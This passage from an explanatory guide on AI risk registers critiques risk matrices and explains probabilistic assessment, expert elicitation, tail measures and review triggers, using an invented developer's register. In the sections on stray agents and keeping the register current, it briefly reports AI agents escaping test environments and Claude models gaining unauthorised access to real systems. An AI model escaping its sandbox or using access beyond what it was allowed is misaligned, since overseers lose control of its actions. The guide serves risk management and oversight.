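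The bands can be words or numbers. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, for example, a likelihood can be "remote" or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year on one site. Under the IEC text, each point on a numerical scale should generally be ten times as large as the one before. The consequence scale should reach the worst credible outcome, and the lowest likelihood band should be low enough for the organisation to accept even that outcome. Otherwise, the matrix will rate every activity that could end in that outcome as intolerable, no matter how much safer it is made.

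Koessler and Schuett like the matrix because it is easy to use and gives leaders and auditors a clear picture. A company using it also has to compare its catastrophic risks with its ordinary ones on the same grid. For this purpose, they suggest adding "global" as a consequence level above "catastrophic". They admit that such comparisons involve value judgements. The people who design the scales have to decide, for example, how many injuries are as bad as a given financial loss.

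### Scoring the invented register

Suppose the developer in the invented register uses these bands, which are also invented:

| Band | Chance per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 20% to 60% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | Over 60% | Over $1 billion |

Each score is the product of the two band numbers, a method many organisations use. The table compares the scores with the expected losses calculated earlier (chance multiplied by loss). The last column shows the range of expected losses that would fall in the same cell of the matrix.

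| Entry | Likelihood × consequence | Score | Expected loss per year | Range for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4, medical advice | 5 × 3 | 15 | $42 million | $6 million to $100 million |
| R1, cyberattack | 3 × 4 | 12 | $50 million | $5 million to $200 million |
| R2, theft of weights | 2 × 5 | 10 | $40 million | $10 million or more |
| R3, stray agents | 5 × 2 | 10 | $7.2 million | $0.6 million to $10 million |

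The medical advice outranks the cyberattack despite having a smaller expected loss. The theft of the weights ties with the stray agents, whose expected loss is less than a fifth as large. The largest possible expected loss in R3's cell is no larger than the smallest in R2's cell, yet both cells score 10.

The bands bias the score towards frequent risks over severe ones. Each step up the consequence scale multiplies the loss by about ten, while a step up the likelihood scale multiplies the chance by only three to five, and by less at the top, yet both count equally in the score.

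The scores also don't show how uncertain the ratings are. Tests of R1's safeguards put the yearly chance of an attack at anywhere from 3% to 21%. The cyberattack would score 8 and rank last at 3%, but would score 16 and rank first at 21%.

The worst ranking error would involve a risk that isn't in the register. A catastrophe with a 0.5% chance per year and a loss of $1 trillion would have an expected loss of $5 billion a year, a hundred times that of the cyberattack, but it would score 1 × 5 = 5, half the score of the stray agents. The top consequence band has no upper limit, so a loss of $1 trillion gets the same score as a loss of $2 billion. This developer has ignored the IEC advice to extend the scale to the worst credible outcome.

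### Why multiplying the ranks has no fixed meaning

The band numbers form an *ordinal* scale, which puts things in order without measuring the distance between them. In a race, for example, the runner who came fourth did not necessarily take twice as long as the runner who came second. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", but multiplying looks reasonable once numbers replace the words.

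Multiplying probabilities by dollars is valid because both are *ratio* scales, on which twice the number means twice the amount. With ordinal ranks, any numbers in the right order would do equally well, so a meaningful result should not depend on which numbers are chosen. But the ranking in the invented register changes if one or both scales use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which Krisper lists as another way to number five levels.

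| Entry | 1 to 5 on both scales | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 on both scales | 1 to 5 for likelihood, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 for consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, cyberattack | 12 | 32 | 24 |
| R2, theft of weights | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| R3, stray agents | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| R4, medical advice | 15 | 64 | 20 |

No risk has changed bands, but the top priority changes from medical advice to theft in the last column, and the other three risks tie in the middle column. Some organisations number their scales from zero, which is worse still because a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band then scores zero however bad it would be.

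The developer also can't add up the scores to get a total risk. The four scores come to 47, but that number has no unit, and Koessler and Schuett warn that two risks in the lowest priority category don't necessarily matter as much as one in the category above. SaferAI proposes that companies compare their total risk with a risk budget, but a matrix doesn't give them a total they can use.

### Cox's results

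Cox examined the mathematics of matrices in general and found problems that go beyond badly chosen numbers. One is poor resolution, because a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. This happens because the ranges for different cells overlap. In the invented register, they overlap so much that somebody who saw only the cells could be sure how only one of the six pairs compares, R2 and R3, and the scores show that pair as a tie.

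Poor resolution also makes it hard to see progress. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people re-score a risk to show that a control has worked. If better filters cut the chance of the cyberattack from 10% to 6%, its expected loss would fall by $20 million a year, but its score would still be 12.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses MIL-STD-882C, a US military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both faults count as frequent, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first fault gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Yet the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

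Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to avoid the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, sets out three conditions for a matrix with red cells for the highest priority and green cells for the lowest:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
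- **Betweenness.** A small rise in likelihood and consequence cannot take a risk from green to red without passing through a colour in between.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size get the same colour, at least among the largest and the smallest.

The last condition covers only the extremes because no grid can meet it in full. A 10% chance of losing $100 million, a 20% chance of losing $50 million and a 50% chance of losing $20 million all have an expected loss of $10 million. On a graph of probability against loss, they lie on a curve, which cuts across the straight edges of the cells.

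These modest conditions rule out most designs. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because some risks just inside the green cell would be larger than some just inside the red. The lowest row and column can't contain red, because they include risks with a likelihood or consequence close to zero. With evenly spaced scales and three colours, 3×3 and 4×4 grids each allow only one colouring. In both, the lowest row and column are green. The 3×3 grid has one red cell in the top corner, the 4×4 has four, and the remaining cells are yellow. Krisper reports that a 5×5 grid allows two colourings.

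Organisations often break these rules. An article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* reports that most of the papers reviewed had inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

The ban on red in the lowest row is awkward for an AI developer, which may want to mark every possible catastrophe red. But if that row covers likelihoods from zero to 1%, a 1 in 110 chance of disaster falls in the same cell as a 1 in a billion chance, and no single colour suits both. The developer would do better to split the row into narrower bands, though this has a drawback too, because people find very low likelihoods difficult to conceptualise, according to the IEC text.

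Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose likelihood and consequence are *negatively correlated*, meaning that the likelier ones tend to do less harm. In an invented example of how this can happen, a likelihood counts as high in a 2×2 matrix if it is above 50%, and a loss counts as high if it is above $50 million. A risk with one high rating is a medium priority, and a risk with none is a low priority.

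| Risk | Chance | Loss | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| B | 70% | $5 million | Medium | $3.5 million |
| C | 5% | $70 million | Medium | $3.5 million |

The matrix ranks both B and C above A, although A's expected loss is four times as large. It gets none of the comparisons right, whereas tossing a coin for each would get half right on average.

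Eight to Late describes negative correlation as quite common. In the invented register, each less likely risk costs more, from R3, the most likely and least expensive, to R2, the least likely and most expensive. Its scores still put four of the six pairs in the right order, with one wrong and one tied. Negative correlation therefore doesn't always ruin a ranking, but a matrix is least reliable when a developer's worst risks are rare and its common risks are mild.

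### How people read the scales

A well-designed matrix can still give poor results if people understand it differently. Krisper gives an example from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. One band covers situations that occur "a few times a year for the great majority of drivers", and the next covers those occurring once a month or more for an average driver. The standard does not make clear where a situation that occurs six times a year belongs, or how many drivers make a great majority. Krisper adds that people misinterpret probabilities even when a scale defines them exactly, and tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

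Cox found that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. The IEC text also warns that people often rate the same risk very differently, which leaves the matrix open to manipulation. Suppose two engineers both call a cyberattack "likely", but one means 15% and the other 50%. The first estimate gives a score of 12 and the second a score of 16, a difference the engineers would miss because they used the same word. A developer can reduce this problem by asking each person for a percentage before anybody mentions a band.

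Researchers have run few experiments on how well people understand the finished matrix. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested 2,699 members of the British public in two online experiments about imaginary floods. Participants answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers, and people who read the same information in a short paragraph averaged 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end did slightly better than those who read the text, averaging 7.75.

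The second experiment changed the labels on the scales. Each step stood for a fivefold increase, and the researchers told all the participants this. People who saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 averaged 7.61 correct answers, while people who saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 averaged 10.39. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading a number off the new labels.

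So the usual labels seem to make people forget how large the steps are, which is also the mistake in the invented developer's scores. Few participants had experience with matrices, and each matrix showed only one or two risks, so professionals with a full register might do better or worse. Even with the better labels, participants got only about 58% of the questions right. A developer that shows a matrix to its board should print the actual percentages and dollar amounts along the sides, and shouldn't assume the directors will read them correctly.

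### What a matrix can still do

Defenders of the matrix accept many of these criticisms. Talbot (2018) concedes that matrices can produce misleading ratings when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda, but values them for keeping a workshop on track and starting a robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is consistent with the experiments in which project groups did better after talking about their risks.

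Better bands can fix some of the errors. Suppose the invented developer follows the IEC advice and makes its likelihood bands tenfold as well: under 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% or more. Each step on either scale now multiplies the expected loss by about ten, so it makes sense to add the ranks instead of multiplying them. The cyberattack and the theft both get 8, the medical advice 7 and the stray agents 6. This ranking is much closer to the order of the expected losses. The one remaining reversal, between the theft and the medical advice, involves a difference of only $2 million. The edges of the bands still matter. If the chance of a cyberattack were 9.9% instead of 10%, its total would drop to 7.

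A developer can also give extra weight to consequence. The IEC text allows this, with care, because multiplying likelihood by consequence can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. Koessler and Schuett suggest that a global catastrophe of middling likelihood could get the highest priority, while a major harm of the highest likelihood gets only the second highest. In the invented register, a consequence scale that doubled at each step put the theft of the model weights first. This weighting is reasonable for a company that worries most about harm it can't undo, but it is a value judgment, and the company should say so at the top of the register.

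When nobody can estimate a risk's likelihood, Koessler and Schuett propose rating *vulnerability* instead, meaning how exposed the company is, based mainly on how well its controls work. For theft of model weights, the developer would ask how many staff can access the servers and whether anyone would notice someone copying the weights out. Those questions are easier to answer than how often a theft will happen. However, a vulnerability rating leaves out how often anyone will try, so a poorly protected asset that no thief wants could outrank a well-guarded one under constant attack.

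*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) offers another fix, a framework that derives public hazard warnings from probabilistic forecasts and lets people evaluate the warnings afterwards. A developer could similarly keep its probabilities in the register and use the matrix only to display them. The developer would have fewer chances than hazard forecasters to check its results, because the events it fears most should almost never happen.

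The strongest argument for the matrix is that it helps people sort risks quickly. According to the IEC text, organisations commonly use it to screen many risks and decide which to refer to senior managers or analyse in more detail. Cox objects to using the matrix's categories to allocate resources, which is a more demanding task than screening. If the invented developer investigated every risk that scored 10 or more, it would investigate all four, and the errors in their order would do little harm.

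The imaginary trillion-dollar catastrophe would still be missed because it scores only 5. The developer therefore needs a second rule that sends every risk in the top consequence band for further analysis, whatever its likelihood. This doesn't violate Cox's conditions, because the rule only requires analysis and doesn't rank the risk as larger than the others.

Sorting also takes less time than arguing over exact ratings. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, advises people to stop pondering whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and to spend the time mapping out possible accidents and checking the critical controls.

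## Recording probabilities and losses instead of scores

A risk matrix can sort a developer's risks, but it can't show whether one exceeds a tolerance such as a 10% chance per year. To show that, the register needs probabilities and losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by SaferAI, argue that capability thresholds leave the same gap. Testing a model against a threshold measures its capabilities without estimating the risk, so the developer can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. Numbers also make disagreement more useful, because experts can find the exact estimate they disagree about.

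The standard method is *probabilistic risk assessment*, which traces the sequences of events that could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. It gained prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*). It suits rare disasters because the steps leading to a disaster are often common enough for someone to have measured them.

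### Breaking R1 into steps

An *event tree* starts with one event and branches at each point where something further may or may not happen. The tree for the cyberattack in the invented register (R1) has three branching points, and each path ends in a different outcome. These figures are also invented.

| Outcome during the year | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No capable gang tries to use the model for a major attack | 100% − 80% | 20% |
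| A gang tries, but the safeguards stop it | 80% × 75% | 60% |
| A gang gets past the safeguards, but its attack fails | 80% × 25% × 50% | 10% |
| A gang gets past the safeguards and its attack succeeds | 80% × 25% × 50% | 10% |

The last row gives the 10% chance recorded in the register. Without safeguards, it would be 80% × 50% = 40%, which is R1's inherent risk.

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The final 50% applies to gangs skilled enough to get past the safeguards, who are probably also better than average at breaking into networks. Using the success rate of ordinary gangs instead would make the result too low.

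Some steps can happen in more than one way. Suppose a gang can enter a network through a phishing email, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If it tries both and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (70% × 80%) = 44%.

Koessler and Schuett think event trees may be too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which involve interactions between technical, economic and political factors. A tree is adequate for R1, where one event follows another. For the stray agents in R3, the developer would first need a method such as STPA to find which combinations of events matter.

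### Asking experts for each step

The 25% in the tree comes from the hired test teams. Nobody has a similar test for the other two steps, so the developer has to ask experts. The Delphi technique is a structured way to collect their estimates.

Suppose a coordinator asks five experts how likely a gang's attack is to succeed once the gang is past the safeguards. In the first round, they answer separately, giving 10%, 30%, 60%, 80% and 90%. The coordinator then sends everybody the numbers and the reasons, without names. The expert who answered 10% had assumed that companies spot an intruder within hours, and another expert replies that some intruders go unnoticed for months. The expert who answered 90% had counted every break-in, including those that do little damage. In the second round, the experts answer 35%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 65%, an average of 50%.

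Much of the disagreement in the first round was about what the question meant, and the second round removed that part. Anonymity also makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague. But all five experts could agree and still be wrong.

Murray and colleagues used a variant in which each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce the errors people make when asked for, say, a 90% range.

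### Simulating the result

Suppose the experts and test teams give the developer these ranges, and the middle value in each row is twice as likely as either of the other two.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable gang tries | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| It gets past the safeguards | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Its attack succeeds | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Multiplying the three low values gives 2.1%, and multiplying the three high values gives 25.2%. Each result has only a 1 in 64 chance of being right, because all three steps would have to turn out low for the first and high for the second.

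A *Monte Carlo simulation* takes this into account. A computer picks a random value for each of the three steps according to the weights, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. For R1, the average result is 10%, and about nine in ten results fall between 3% and 20%. About 39% of the results exceed the developer's 10% tolerance, and recording that figure is more informative than recording "tolerable, with no margin".

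This calculation treats errors in the three steps as independent. But an expert who overrates criminals at one step may also overrate them at the next. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the values in each run from the same expert, so that one person's optimism or pessimism affects every step.

The simulation can also vary the size of the loss. The $500 million in the register is then the average loss per successful attack. Suppose that 60% of successful attacks cost $300 million, 35% cost $600 million and 5% cost $2.2 billion. Of 100,000 simulated years, about 90,000 would have no successful attack, 6,000 would have a $300 million loss, 3,500 a $600 million loss and 500 a $2.2 billion loss.

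### Measuring the bad years

*Expected loss* is the average loss over all those years, including years when nothing happens. For R1 it is $50 million, although no single year costs that amount.

An *exceedance curve* shows the chance that a year's loss will be larger than any given amount. R1's curve starts at 10%, drops to 4% for losses above $300 million and to 0.5% for losses above $600 million, and reaches zero at $2.2 billion. The developer can state a tolerance as a point that the curve must not rise above, such as a 1% chance per year of losing more than $1 billion.

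Two other measures summarise the high-loss end of the curve. The 95% *value at risk* is the smallest amount that a year's losses have at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. The 95% *conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst 5% of years.

| Entry | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing over $1 billion | 95% value at risk | 95% conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
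| R1, cyberattack | $50 million | 0.5% | $300 million | $700 million |
| R4, medical advice | $42 million | 0% | $60 million | $60 million |
| R2, theft of weights | $40 million | 2% | $0 | $800 million |
| R3, stray agents | $7.2 million | 0% | $8 million | $8 million |

The theft of the weights ranks third by expected loss, but its 2% chance of a $2 billion loss is twice what the tolerance allows. Value at risk at the 95% level doesn't show this problem. It is zero, because 98 years in 100 pass without a theft. Conditional value at risk does show it, because it averages the losses in the worst five years out of 100. Two of those years cost $2 billion each and three cost nothing, for an average of $800 million.

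Unlike scores in a matrix, expected losses can be added together, and for these four risks they total $139.2 million a year. Combining the chances of extreme losses takes more care. If the risks are independent, the chance that total losses across the register exceed $1 billion in a year is about 2.5%, with roughly four-fifths of that chance coming from R2 and the rest from R1. A developer needs this sort of total to keep to an overall risk budget.

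A tail measure is only as accurate as the estimates of the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme events hard to judge intuitively, and suggest modelling them separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to see the probability of exceeding a certain loss rather than an expected loss.

### Attempts to estimate AI risks

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated the damage from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first did this for attackers without AI, then asked how each number would change if the attackers had a model that could solve certain hacking exercises. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general method.

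Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set of answers would have required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI skill. For the other attacks, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds.

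The researchers could compare the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware attacks. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, sometimes 70% lower. These differences grew when the researchers multiplied the estimates, and the human figures for how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

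The AI available in October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The decreases were partly due to the simulated experts giving narrow, symmetrical ranges that left out the most expensive outcomes. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results can help people compare risks and set priorities.

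Wisakanto and colleagues offer a workbook in which an assessor breaks a scenario into steps, estimates each one and records the evidence. The assessor then picks a likelihood band, each ten times as wide as the next, and one of six severity levels that run from a single death to more than 500 million. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. This protects against underestimating a single risk, but a developer that added up the results would overstate its total risk.

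The workbook was still an early test version in 2025. Its two lowest likelihood bands leave a gap between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million, so a 1 in a billion chance doesn't fit in any band.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used a similar formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to estimate the additional harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They had no expert panel and describe their inputs as illustrative. Their best-supported figure is the total cost of cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion a year, and even that has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, so a developer that started from reported losses would get a baseline about one-thirtieth as large. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

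*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, carried out in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance of harm over five years from the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository, each rating the risks they knew about. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Assuming no new mitigations, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%.

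The 95% confidence interval for that figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average opinion and gives little information about how far individual experts disagreed or whether they were right. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The survey also covers AI worldwide, so a developer can't copy its percentages into a register of its own risks.

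### Why AI has no agreed tolerance

In aviation, the regulator sets the risk tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A failure is catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, through a democratic process, because society has to accept the risk. In early 2025, they found that no AI developer had explicitly stated a tolerance as a probability of a given harm. Developers were setting tolerances implicitly through the safeguards they chose, and outsiders mostly couldn't tell what those tolerances were.

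AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, because an hour with a language model might produce a recipe or a cyberattack. It is also unclear whether a limit should apply to a model, a company or the whole industry, because risks that look small for each company can add up.

Developers also define their limits in different terms. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm at "severe scale", while OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must exceed 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. These definitions help settle which harms to count, but a tolerance also needs a maximum probability. Ziosi and colleagues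 list risk acceptance as an area where frontier AI still has open problems.

A developer can still write down its own tolerance, as the invented developer did with its 1% limit. Outsiders may think that limit is far too high, but writing it down gives them a specific figure to criticise.

### How much the numbers are worth

Many people doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), a post on the OECD's AI blog, argues that history offers little evidence about many emerging AI risks, that models change quickly, and that tests don't always predict how a model will behave after release. It describes a guide that advises governments to rely less on prediction and more on resilience, which means reducing society's weak points, limiting how far harm spreads and staying able to adapt. This is sensible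 when estimates are poor, and a developer can both estimate probabilities and build resilience. The last step in R1's tree, for instance, depends partly on how quickly companies notice an intruder, which is one kind of resilience.

Data is scarce even for cybercrime, which happens every day. Attackers reveal little about their work, especially their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. A new kind of attack has a baseline of zero, so multiplying the baseline by any effect of AI gives zero. An event tree helps only if there is evidence for some of its steps, and in R1 the developer can measure one of the three.

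A figure such as "10.0%" can also make a guess look like a measurement. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead, and argue that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more valuable than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Broad bands show the uncertainty better, but it compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. If the probability of each of three steps could be anywhere within a tenfold band, the product could vary a thousandfold.

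Money is a poor measure of some harms. Murray and colleagues count only economic damage, although they note that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. Putting deaths and dollars on one scale requires a price for a life, and published scales set that price inconsistently. The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues matches 700 deaths with $7 billion, or $10 million per death, but 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million per death. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths at the same level as $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, and acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. A register can avoid this problem by recording deaths, injuries and money separately, with a tolerance for each. Where no unit fits, Campos and colleagues suggest describing a harmful scenario in words and setting a maximum probability for it.

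A range is most useful when every value in it leads to the same decision. Suppose experts' estimates of the probability that the weights are stolen (R2) vary from 1.5% to 6% a year. The whole range is above the 1% limit, so the developer can act without resolving the disagreement.

R1's range of 3% to 20% includes the tolerance of 10%, so it doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable, but it can help the developer decide what to measure next. If more testing confirmed that exactly 25% of gangs get past the safeguards, the range would narrow to about 5% to 16%. Learning that exactly 50% of their attacks succeed would narrow it only to about 4% to 18%, and learning exactly how likely a gang is to try would hardly change it. The developer therefore has another reason to hire more test teams.

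Some risks are so uncertain that a range of estimates doesn't help to rank them. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and experts put its yearly chance anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $100 billion a year, so the risk could rank just above the stray agents or far above everything else in the register. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much. If nine experts say 1 in 100,000 and one says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, a thousand times the median of 1 in 100,000, and the evidence doesn't show which is better. Here the developer should record the average, the median and the experts' reasons, and base its decision on something it can observe, such as whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

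## Keeping the register current

The ratings in a risk register soon go out of date because developers keep changing their models, tools and safeguards, and conditions outside the company change too. The register can stay current only if the developer decides in advance what will trigger a review of an entry, because busy risk owners seldom reopen entries unprompted.

### What should trigger an update

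Six kinds of trigger cover most of the ways an entry can go out of date. The examples below belong to the invented register.

| Trigger | Invented example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Three months have passed since test teams attacked the safeguards in R1 | Whether the KCI still stands at 25% |
| Life-cycle stage | Staff start using the next model for their own work | Inherent risk and current mitigations in every entry |
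| Jump in capability or computing power | The next model completes 75% of the hacking tasks | The KCI that R1's if-then rule now requires |
| New tools around the same model | Agents get permission to send email | Sources and likelihood in R3 |
| Incident | Somebody copies part of the weights to an unapproved server | Likelihood and mitigations in R2 |
| Outside change | Another company's agents break out of a test | Likelihood in R3 |

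A calendar review catches slow changes that nobody would report as an event, such as staff getting used to ignoring alerts. The other triggers catch sudden changes, which may come the day after a quarterly review. These triggers work only if somebody notices the change, so a developer needs calendar reviews as well.

The information an entry can hold depends on the model's life-cycle stage. Campos and colleagues want developers to finish most of the analysis while planning a model, including forecasting which mitigations it will need. They suggest basing the forecast on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it. During training and before release, the developer has to measure the KRIs and look for surprises through open-ended red teaming. An entry therefore starts out full of forecasts, which the developer should replace with measurements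 as they become available. After release, the developer can add evidence from real use.

New tools are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI assessors gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for considering how improvements made after training affect a model's abilities. Ten companies scored that low on monitoring outside changes, such as criminals becoming more skilled. Incidents at other companies are also outside changes. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* mentions recent cases in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their test environments. Each case gave the other three companies a reason to reopen an entry like R3.

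### Review intervals in published frameworks

Developers choose their own review intervals unless the law sets a deadline, and the SaferAI assessors found that seven of the twelve frameworks don't commit to a regular schedule. At least four companies named an interval. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised to do so at least every six months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. G42 promised internal reports on its evaluation results at least every six months. Anthropic got full marks for combining a fixed period with a measure of computing power.

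Anthropic used to repeat its full assessment after six months of improvements made since training, or after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in how efficiently a developer uses it. Those triggers no longer apply, and they appear only in the changelog of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those already covered. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it analyses that model within 30 days. The 30 days begin with the determination rather than the first use, so a slow decision also delays the update.

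Unlike the new rule, the old one had a trigger based on computing power, which brought reviews forward when progress sped up. In an example from the policy, effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and a fourfold rise takes only 3.8 months. With a fixed six-month interval, the developer would then miss as much change between reviews as occurs in an ordinary year. The current policy relies on people judging when a model is "significantly" more capable. A developer could reasonably keep a numerical trigger in its register even if its public policy has none.

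Shorter intervals aren't always better. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that, a year later, it had finished its latest round three days late and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The missing techniques make that explanation plausible, though a sceptic might say the company missed a deadline and then relaxed it. One compromise is to set different intervals for cheap and expensive evidence. The invented developer could run its automated hacking tasks every month and hire test teams twice a year.

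### Version history and dated evidence

For each change to an entry, the register should give the old and new values, the date, the reason and the approver's name. If the estimated chance of a cyberattack in R1 fell from 15% to 10%, for example, a reader would need to know whether the filters had improved, the testers had tried less hard or somebody had changed the definition of a major attack.

A register also needs a record of changes to its definitions. Anthropic publishes the old versions of its policy, several with marked-up copies showing the changes. According to the changelog, the company revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July revision clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Someone who compared a June rating with an August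 one without knowing this could mistake a change in definition for a change in risk.

A promise to update can weaken between versions of a framework. According to the SaferAI assessors, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework said that a model's safety case "will be updated" through red teaming and revised threat models, but version 3.0 said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

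Each incident needs at least three dates: when it happened, when somebody noticed it and when the entry changed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why. The company had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the search had missed. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as severe. A register with only the date of discovery would place the January incident in August, making the problem look newer than it was.

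Late discoveries can also show that an old rating was wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter. As a result, its rating for the risk of known chemical and biological weapons got worse. The developer should then mark the earlier ratings as mistaken but leave them visible, so that people can later check how often its ratings turn out to be too low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly published the original and updated versions of one of its reviews together, with an appendix on the differences.

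Evidence can also have an expiry date. Anthropic's risk reports describe its models as they were on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so the information in a new report may already be a month old. In the invented register, the test teams' result of 13 November 2026 could expire after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its filters. The entry would then read "out of date" until somebody repeated the test.

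### Closing and reopening entries

A developer can close an entry when the source of the risk is gone or when another entry covers it. For example, it could close R4 if the model stopped answering questions about health and tests confirmed this. It can't close R2 just by deleting its own copy of an old model, because a thief may already have another copy.

A year without an incident is a poor reason to close an entry. R2 is so rare that a year without a theft is very weak evidence that the danger has gone.

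A closed entry should stay in the register, with the reason for closing it and the evidence that would reopen it. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025 and took up manipulation in another document a year later. If it had said what evidence would reopen the entry, outsiders could have told whether such evidence had prompted its return to the subject.

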